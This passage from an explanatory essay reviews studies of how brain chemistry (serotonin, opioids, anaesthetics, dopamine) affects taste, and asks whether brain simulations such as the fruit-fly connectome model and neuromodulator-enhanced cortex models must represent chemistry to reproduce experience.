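| Rating | After the control drink | After the drink without tryptophan |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of bitterness | 27.2 | 35.6 |
| Strength of sourness | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| Pleasantness of bitterness (−50 to +50) | about −11 | about −15 |

The drink did not change how strong or pleasant sugar tasted to the women, nor did it affect their mood. Without tryptophan, they detected salt slightly more often, but not sweet, sour or bitter substances. The researchers suspect that the women were more willing to say they tasted something, although this would not explain why only salt was affected.

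Smith and colleagues argue that the drink affected the brain rather than the tongue. Their reasons are that taste buds seem to make serotonin mainly from a different starting material, and that serotonin outside the brain lasts for days. The argument is plausible, but they measured tryptophan in the blood, not serotonin in the brain or tongue. The experiment is still better evidence than the antidepressant studies that brain chemistry affects how strong a taste seems. Its clearest effects were on bitterness, so it provides little evidence about sweetness.

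### Opioids and the pleasure of sweet drinks

Opioid drugs seem to affect how much people enjoy sweetness. In *Sweet taste pleasantness is modulated by morphine and naltrexone*, Eikemo, Løseth and colleagues gave 49 men morphine (which activates opioid receptors), naltrexone (which blocks them) and a placebo, at least a week apart. Neither the men nor the researchers knew which drug was which, and the men guessed correctly a third of the time, as they would by chance. The men tasted five sugar solutions, spat them out and rated how sweet and pleasant they were.

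The sweetest drink contained about twice as much sugar as cola. Morphine made it more pleasant and naltrexone made it less pleasant, but neither drug had this effect on the weaker drinks. Twenty-six of the men generally liked the drinks less as they got sweeter. Morphine had a similar effect on these men and on those who liked sweeter drinks, so it did not simply strengthen the reaction a person already had.

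In *Effects of opioid blockade on taste perception across smoking status*, Anker and al'Absi (2025) compared naltrexone with a placebo in smokers and non-smokers, and found no change in how pleasant a sweet solution was. Their solution was sweeter than the strongest one Eikemo and colleagues used, so a lack of sugar cannot explain the different results. They also used a different pleasantness scale and included women, either of which might matter. Smokers who had not been asked to abstain rated salt about 10 points weaker after naltrexone, but no less pleasant.

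Morphine and naltrexone may alter the pleasure of a very sweet drink, but the result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, it resembles Cabanac's finding that sugar tasted less pleasant after people had swallowed enough of it, though here the researchers changed a signal in the nervous system rather than the person's need for food.

### General anaesthetics

Anaesthetics have a much larger effect. A patient who has had enough propofol will not taste sugar on the tongue, or report feeling anything. Propofol attaches to receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. These receptors are channels that let chloride ions into neurons, and propofol keeps them open for longer, which makes the neurons harder to excite. Ketamine blocks a type of channel that the transmitter glutamate opens. Gases such as isoflurane act on several targets, including GABA receptors and channels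 that let potassium out of neurons.

Under these drugs, neurons fire in different patterns and distant parts of the cortex communicate less effectively. Xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can also cause unconsciousness, probably in part by blocking the same glutamate channels as ketamine. So chemically very different substances can have similar effects on experience, which suggests that their effects on neurons are what matter. But they all act on real receptors and channels, so a biological naturalist would also expect them to have similar effects.

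It is also hard to tell whether anaesthesia has removed experience. Ketamine can leave people unresponsive but dreaming vividly. During some operations, doctors have used a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, and a minority of apparently unconscious patients then squeezed a hand on request. Most of them remembered nothing afterwards. A patient who reports no experience may therefore have had one and forgotten it.

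### Two explanations for the same results

Changing the chemistry of the nervous system can change how well people recognise a taste, how strong it seems and perhaps how pleasant it is. Noradrenaline, serotonin and opioids might have these effects only because they change which neurons fire and when. Or they might contribute to experience directly, so that a different chemical state would feel different even if every neuron fired in the same way.

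Fan and colleagues stimulated the locus coeruleus in mice and found that the activity of the neurons they measured changed. If the mice did taste something different, the change in firing could have been the whole cause, or noradrenaline could have contributed something more. A program could apply the rule r′ = mr + a to a modelled neuron without any noradrenaline, but that would reproduce only the effect on firing.

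The human studies have the same limitation. Every drug in them probably changed both the chemistry and the firing of neurons, so nobody can tell from the results whether the change in taste depended on the chemistry or the firing.

#### Why a person's report cannot settle it

Suppose one of Eikemo's volunteers took a drug that made sugar water taste twice as pleasant without changing when any of his neurons fired. This would distinguish between the two explanations, because the chemistry and the taste would change but the firing would not.

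He records how pleasant the drink is by moving a marker on a screen. Signals from his brain make neurons in his spinal cord fire, and those neurons make the muscles that move his hand contract. If every neuron fires just as it would have without the drug, his hand moves the same way and the marker stops in the same place. If he describes the taste aloud instead, the muscles of his mouth and throat produce the same words.

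If the drug never changed any neuron's firing, nothing he did could reveal the change in taste, even a week later. To say then that the drink had tasted unusually good, he would need some neuron to fire differently when he remembered it or spoke about it. He probably could not even think that the drink was better than usual, since a different thought would presumably involve different firing. Brain scans and electrodes could not detect the change either, because they measure neural activity or its effects on the blood. A chemical test could detect the drug in his brain, but not how it changed the taste.

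The same reasoning applies to a mouse that licks a spout or chooses between two bottles. It is also why no one could tell from Ruth's words whether the silicon had changed her experience.

Someone might conclude from philosophical arguments that such a change in taste could not happen. On Dennett's view, nothing about the volunteer's experience would have changed, and Chalmers would probably find so large an unnoticed change implausible. These arguments are reasons to prefer the explanation in terms of firing, but they don't rest on the drug studies, so a biological naturalist can reject them without disputing any of the measurements.

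In practice, researchers could not confirm that a drug had left the firing of every neuron unchanged. Fan and colleagues recorded only excitatory neurons, in part of the gustatory cortex on one side of the brain. If a person reported a different taste while the recorded neurons fired as before, the most likely explanation would be that the firing of other neurons had changed.

### Chemical changes with later effects

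Experiments could still answer the narrower question of whether the firing of neurons in one region reflects everything that affects what the brain does next. A chemical could change a neuron's internal state or the strength of its synapses without immediately changing when it fires. The effect might appear only the next time the animal tasted the same thing.

Dopamine seems to affect how mice remember tastes. In *Photostimulation of Ventral Tegmental Area-Insular Cortex Dopaminergic Inputs Enhances the Salience*, Gil-Lievana, Ramírez-Mejía and colleagues (2022) gave mice a saccharin or quinine solution so weak that they normally showed no sign of remembering it the next day. The researchers used light to stimulate dopamine cells in the midbrain of some of the mice while they drank it for the first time. A day later, these mice preferred the saccharin to water or avoided the quinine, depending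 on which they had tasted, while control mice did neither. Blocking one family of dopamine receptors in the insula impaired the memory for unpleasant tastes but not for pleasant ones.

In a separate test with only nine mice, the same kind of stimulation did not change how the mice licked familiar tastes, so it did not seem to make those tastes more or less palatable. But in the memory experiment, the stimulated mice drank less of the new solution while the light was on. The researchers did not record neurons in the insula during these sessions, but their earlier work had shown that the stimulation changes activity there, so the firing at the time might have predicted the later memory.

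A stronger experiment would record those neurons while mice tasted the solution, then compare trials in which the neurons fired in the same way but received different amounts of dopamine. If the mice remembered the taste better when the neurons received more dopamine, the recorded firing alone would not explain the difference. The researchers would also need to rule out differences elsewhere in the brain as the cause.

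That result would count against any simulation that tracked only which neurons fired and when. A better simulation would also have to model dopamine and its slower effects on cells and their connections, but the experiment would not show that feeling needs the real molecule.

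## Computer models of brains and the chemistry they leave out

A simulation may have to include the effects of many chemicals besides dopamine, and nobody knows in advance how much chemistry a model needs to behave like a brain. Researchers can investigate this by building a model that leaves out most of the chemistry and comparing it with a real animal, as one team has done for taste in the fruit fly.

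### Eleven levels of detail

In 2007, specialists in neuroscience, computing and nanotechnology met in Oxford to discuss how somemight copy a human brain in software. The report that followed, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), adapted a scale of detail from John Fiala, one of the participants. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps what the previous one contains and adds more detail.

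| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual impulses and the changing state of synapses |
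| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
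| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The integrate-and-fire neuron belongs at level 4 and represents no chemicals. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations belong at level 5, and transmitter concentrations first appear at level 6. In an informal poll, most participants thought that copying a brain would require a model between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped that a less detailed model would do, and two thought that the earliest emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were educated guesses, since nobody had built anything that could test them.

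A modeller can safely leave out the details below some level only if they make no separate difference to what happens above it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following each atom, but they cannot predict turbulence in a fluid without following its smallest eddies. In a brain model, a simple rule for how a synapse strengthens or weakens signals might replace all the chemistry inside the synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists.

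The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later said the report was not really a roadmap. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he objected that it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to work out the rules of an unknown system. He considers that problem fundamental to deciding how much detail is enough.

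Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that, if the largest computers kept improving at the rate of the time, they would be fast enough to model a human brain at level 4 in 2019 and at level 5 in 2033. The earlier date now looks reasonable as a forecast of computing power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations, run on large clusters of processors, that approach the size of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. None of these is a copy of anyone's brain, because the largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre.

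Memory is now a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse's brain would need about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single advanced chip can manage, but also one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Adding chemistry would require even more memory, because every chemical quantity is another number to store for each cell or synapse.

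### When does a simulation become an emulation?

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition uses two rules:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the brain's state and I is its input, such as signals from the tongue. The rule f gives the brain's next state, and g gives its output O, such as speech or licking. A program has its own state and its own versions of f and g. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its version of f is also the same as the brain's once we pair each brain state with a program state.

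This pairing allows numbers to stand in for molecules. A stored number in the program can represent the amount of noradrenaline in the brain, and the definition requires only that the program's states change in the same way as the brain's. Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate term, mind emulation, for a brain emulation that also produces experience, and they set aside the question of how to achieve one.

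Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. They also define a minimal brain emulation, the least a model must include to count as an emulation. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate for accuracy but may still be inaccurate. To set the minimum, they compare models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the capacity to learn and the treatment of neuromodulators. The neuromodulator scale runs from none, through a single one such as dopamine, to several systems that affect one another.

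They do not claim to know which biological details an accurate emulation needs. The possibilities they list include glia, hormones, neuropeptides (peptides that neurons release as signals), ion concentrations and the spread of signalling molecules through tissue. They regard this as an empirical question and leave consciousness out of their report.

Most models still omit neuromodulators, partly because they are hard to measure. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about which molecules they contain. Sensors can detect particular transmitters in living brains, but they cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals. The list of signals is also incomplete. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and cited an estimate that about 50 more transmitters remained to be found. Zanichelli and colleagues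 recommend measuring as much as possible in worms, fish larvae and flies, then finding out which details a model can do without.

### The fruit fly's response to sugar

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain. They took the connections from a map that other researchers had made with an electron microscope, which contains about 50 million synapses. Their model neuron follows a version of the integrate-and-fire rule:

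dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, and g is the input still arriving from its synapses. When an impulse reaches the neuron, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse that carries it, then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, so its voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. If one impulse arrives through 100 synapses, g jumps by 27.5 millivolts, but the voltage rises by only about 4.3 and the neuron doesn't fire. An impulse through 200 synapses would raise the voltage by about 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to make the neuron fire.

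This model represents the brain's chemistry mainly as a plus or minus sign. The researchers used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether its impulses raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. Otherwise, all synapses have the same strength and all neurons follow the same rule. The figure of 0.275 millivolts was the only one the researchers were free to adjust.

The researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at a chosen rate, without simulating any sugar, and watched which other neurons responded. At 10 impulses a second, 45 neurons became active, and at 200 impulses a second, 455 did. At high enough rates, these included MN9, a neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in 1 of 100 runs, compared with all of the runs that used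 the real connections. So the response depended on how the fly's neurons are connected.

Firing the bitter-sensing neurons at the same time suppressed MN9, just as bitter substances stop real flies from feeding. The model also correctly predicted a new effect of Ir94e neurons, taste cells that earlier researchers had linked to a liking for weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies extended their proboscises less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to one 20 times as concentrated.

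In the model, about two-thirds of the neurons that responded to sugar also responded to water. In *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*, Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni (2024) traced the wiring from four groups of taste cells. They found that the first neurons to receive signals from these cells mostly kept the tastes separate, while the neurons after them overlapped more. The fly's wiring therefore partly supports both theories of how nervous systems represent tastes.

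#### How accurate were the predictions?

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with what they observed. Most of these tests came from one experiment, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in turn and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. Four of the other 95 also caused movement. But predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 per cent. Shiu and colleagues report that accuracy was 84 per cent without this experiment, which is a fairer measure of the model and still impressive for one so simple.

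The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct pores between them, neuropeptides that act at a distance, and differences in how receptors respond. It also has no internal states such as hunger. Hunger changes how a real fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, but the model, unlike Cabanac's volunteers, would respond to the same sugar signal the same way before and after a meal.

Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend their proboscises, but it had no such effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another neuron that normally suppresses feeding. Neurons in the model fire only when stimulated, so there was nothing for Phantom to silence. If they are right, the model failed here because it lacked background activity, which a modeller could add without any new chemistry.

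The other mistake involved a neuron type called Usnea. Silencing it makes real flies less likely to extend their proboscises to sugar, but the model predicted no such effect. The researchers suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, so in those neurons alone they reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides. These flies behaved like flies with Usnea silenced. This is good evidence that a chemical process missing from the model affects how a fly responds to sugar, although the experiment did not identify the neuropeptide or show how it acts.

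### Signals outside the wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* cites critics who ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. This may be partly because neurons also affect one another through chemicals that drift between cells, which a wiring map doesn't show.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms while recording the other neurons in the head. They measured responses for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable connection in 1,310. They then compared the response strengths with those predicted by a model based on the wiring.

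The model predicted the responses poorly. Its R², which would be 1 for a perfect fit, was below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Adjusting the strengths of the connections to suit the measurements improved the fit, but it was still poor. The researchers also studied 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and certain other chemicals outside synapses. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, as one would expect if signals that bypass the wiring caused part of the mismatch.

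For example, a neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms they responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. Across the head, 53 pairs of neurons were connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second, so neuropeptides can do more than slowly adjust a neuron's sensitivity.

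The worms could not move during the recordings, so the results cover the activity of neurons but not behaviour. The light-sensitive worms were also much less active than normal ones before the researchers immobilised them. A chemical can drift across a worm's head far more quickly than across a mammal's brain, so Randi and colleagues caution that chemical signals of this kind may be slower or weaker in larger animals. Even so, anyone who models a brain from its wiring alone now needs some evidence that chemicals outside the synapses make little difference in that brain.

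Randi and colleagues built another simulation directly from the responses they had measured. It predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring-based model did. This simulation has no variable for any neuropeptide. If stimulating RID excites another neuron through a neuropeptide, the program only records how the second neuron's activity follows from RID's. A model can therefore include a chemical's effect without representing the chemical. Such a model would probably fail if the amount of the chemical changed, for example because the worm was starving, and the modeller would then need to represent the chemical. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* offers a draft map to start from, showing which neurons can signal to which others by neuropeptides. The map is based on the genes the neurons use and on tests of which neuropeptides bind to which receptors.

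### Putting neuromodulators into the equations

Researchers at Newcastle University, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland and several Spanish institutions have added neuromodulators to a much more detailed model of a piece of rat cortex that receives touch signals from the hind leg (Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*). They measured the fibres that release acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin in each layer of the cortex in two-week-old rats, then placed release sites at matching densities among 163,528 simulated neurons.

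When a simulated fibre releases one of these chemicals, the program opens an extra channel in the receiving neuron. The current through a channel of this kind is

I = G(E − V)

where G is how far the channel is open, V is the neuron's voltage, and E is the voltage towards which the channel pulls it. For acetylcholine acting on large neurons in the deep layers, the researchers set E to 0 millivolts and the maximum G to about 0.31 nanosiemens. If the neuron is at −65 millivolts, the current is at most 0.31 × 65, or about 20 picoamps, and it pushes the neuron towards firing. For similar neurons nearer the surface, E is −80 and the maximum G is about 0.66, so the current is 0.66 × (−15), or about −10 picoamps, and it holds the neuron back. The same modelled chemical can thus excite one cell and inhibit another, as the real one does.

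The researchers started the model in a state like deep sleep, in which the neurons fired together in slow waves about twice a second. They then activated the fibres for two seconds and measured how much the power of the slow waves fell. Neuroscientists disagree about whether neuromodulators act mainly at synapses or spread more widely, so the researchers simulated both.

| Modelled chemical | Fibres | Fall in slow waves, release at synapses | Fall, diffuse release from 10% of fibres | Fall, diffuse release from 90% of fibres |
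|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 281 | 68% | 78% | 99% |
| Dopamine | 102 | 49% | 50% | 68% |
| Serotonin | 53 | 87% | 99% | 97% |

Serotonin also produced a faster rhythm, at 5 to 8 cycles a second. The acetylcholine result agrees with animal experiments in which activating the cells that release acetylcholine made cortical activity less synchronised. The dopamine and serotonin results are less certain. The researchers had to take much of their information about dopamine from other parts of the cortex, and they knew of no measurements of either chemical's effect on the network in this region that they could check the model against.

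Newcastle University's press release *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* (2026) states that the work resolves the debate about how acetylcholine is released. Colangelo and colleagues did find that release at synapses fits the existing data better, but they expect conclusive evidence to come from detailed three-dimensional maps of the release sites. The simulation measured rhythms, not consciousness. Because it only calculated those rhythms, they would not meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement that the rhythms be physical.

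Colangelo and colleagues did not model the chains of reactions that neuromodulators set off inside cells, because researchers do not yet know enough about them. Instead, the extra channels represent the result of those reactions. This may be adequate for two seconds of simulated waking, but a model would need more than these channels to simulate a chemical that changed how a neuron responded the next day.

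#### Receptors across the whole cortex

Another model covers the entire human cortex in much less detail. EBRAINS's *New brain model suggests how regional chemistry shapes large-scale neural activity* explains that most models on this scale treat every region as if it worked the same way. In *Spatially structured heterogeneity shapes large-scale cortical dynamics*, Dalla Porta, Fousek and colleagues (2026) instead gave each of 68 regions its own density of one family of acetylcholine receptors, taken from maps of real brains. The regions then coordinated their activity better, and information flowed between them more effectively, than in a version where all regions were alike. Slow waves like those of sleep also appeared in some regions while the rest of the cortex stayed in a state like waking, as sometimes happens in sleep-deprived people.

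Comparing the two versions shows that regional differences in chemistry can affect the behaviour of a whole cortex. But the model needed only a set of numbers for receptor density to produce the difference, which suggests that modellers can capture some important effects of chemistry with little added detail.

Domenico Guarino, Ilaria Carannante and Alain Destexhe found similar effects when they fitted equations to recordings of seven types of neuron under the influence of five neuromodulators. According to EBRAINS's *A new modelling framework reveals how neuromodulators reshape brain activity*, each chemical either switched a neuron into a different mode of activity or scaled its existing activity up or down, much as noradrenaline did to many neurons in the mouse gustatory cortex. If this holds for more types of neuron, a simulation might need only a few extra numbers per cell to reproduce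 a neuromodulator's effect on firing.

### What a more accurate model could settle

These models show that a simulation doesn't have to leave chemistry out. A modeller can represent acetylcholine as a current, a receptor density or a change in how a cell responds, and can add neuropeptides once someone has measured their effects. Nobody has yet shown that this would be enough to match a whole brain, even a worm's. But if a model fails because it lacks a chemical, researchers have a reason to add that chemical's effects to the program.

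In a program, a modeller can also easily remove the simulated dopamine while making every neuron fire exactly as before, which would be almost impossible in an animal. The modeller could then check whether the simulated preference for saccharin remained the next day. The result would apply to real mice only if the model's rules for dopamine were correct.

No similar experiment would show whether the model tasted the saccharin. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a sufficiently successful emulation would be persuasive evidence that the same mental state can occur in different materials. How persuasive it should be depends on a person's prior beliefs. A program that behaved just like a person would be strong evidence against Penrose's view that no computer can calculate what a brain does, and would refute the claim that computers can never match the abilities of a conscious animal. But Searle's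 objection doesn't depend on behaviour, so the same success need not weaken it.

The simulated fly sends a feeding signal when its sugar-sensing neurons fire, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that it tastes sweetness. A functionalist can doubt it because the model lacks hunger, neuropeptides and background activity, so it is not organised like a real fly's brain. Adding these features would gradually remove these reasons for doubt. A biological naturalist would still doubt it, because the added neuropeptides, like the rest of the model, would be numbers rather than chemicals.
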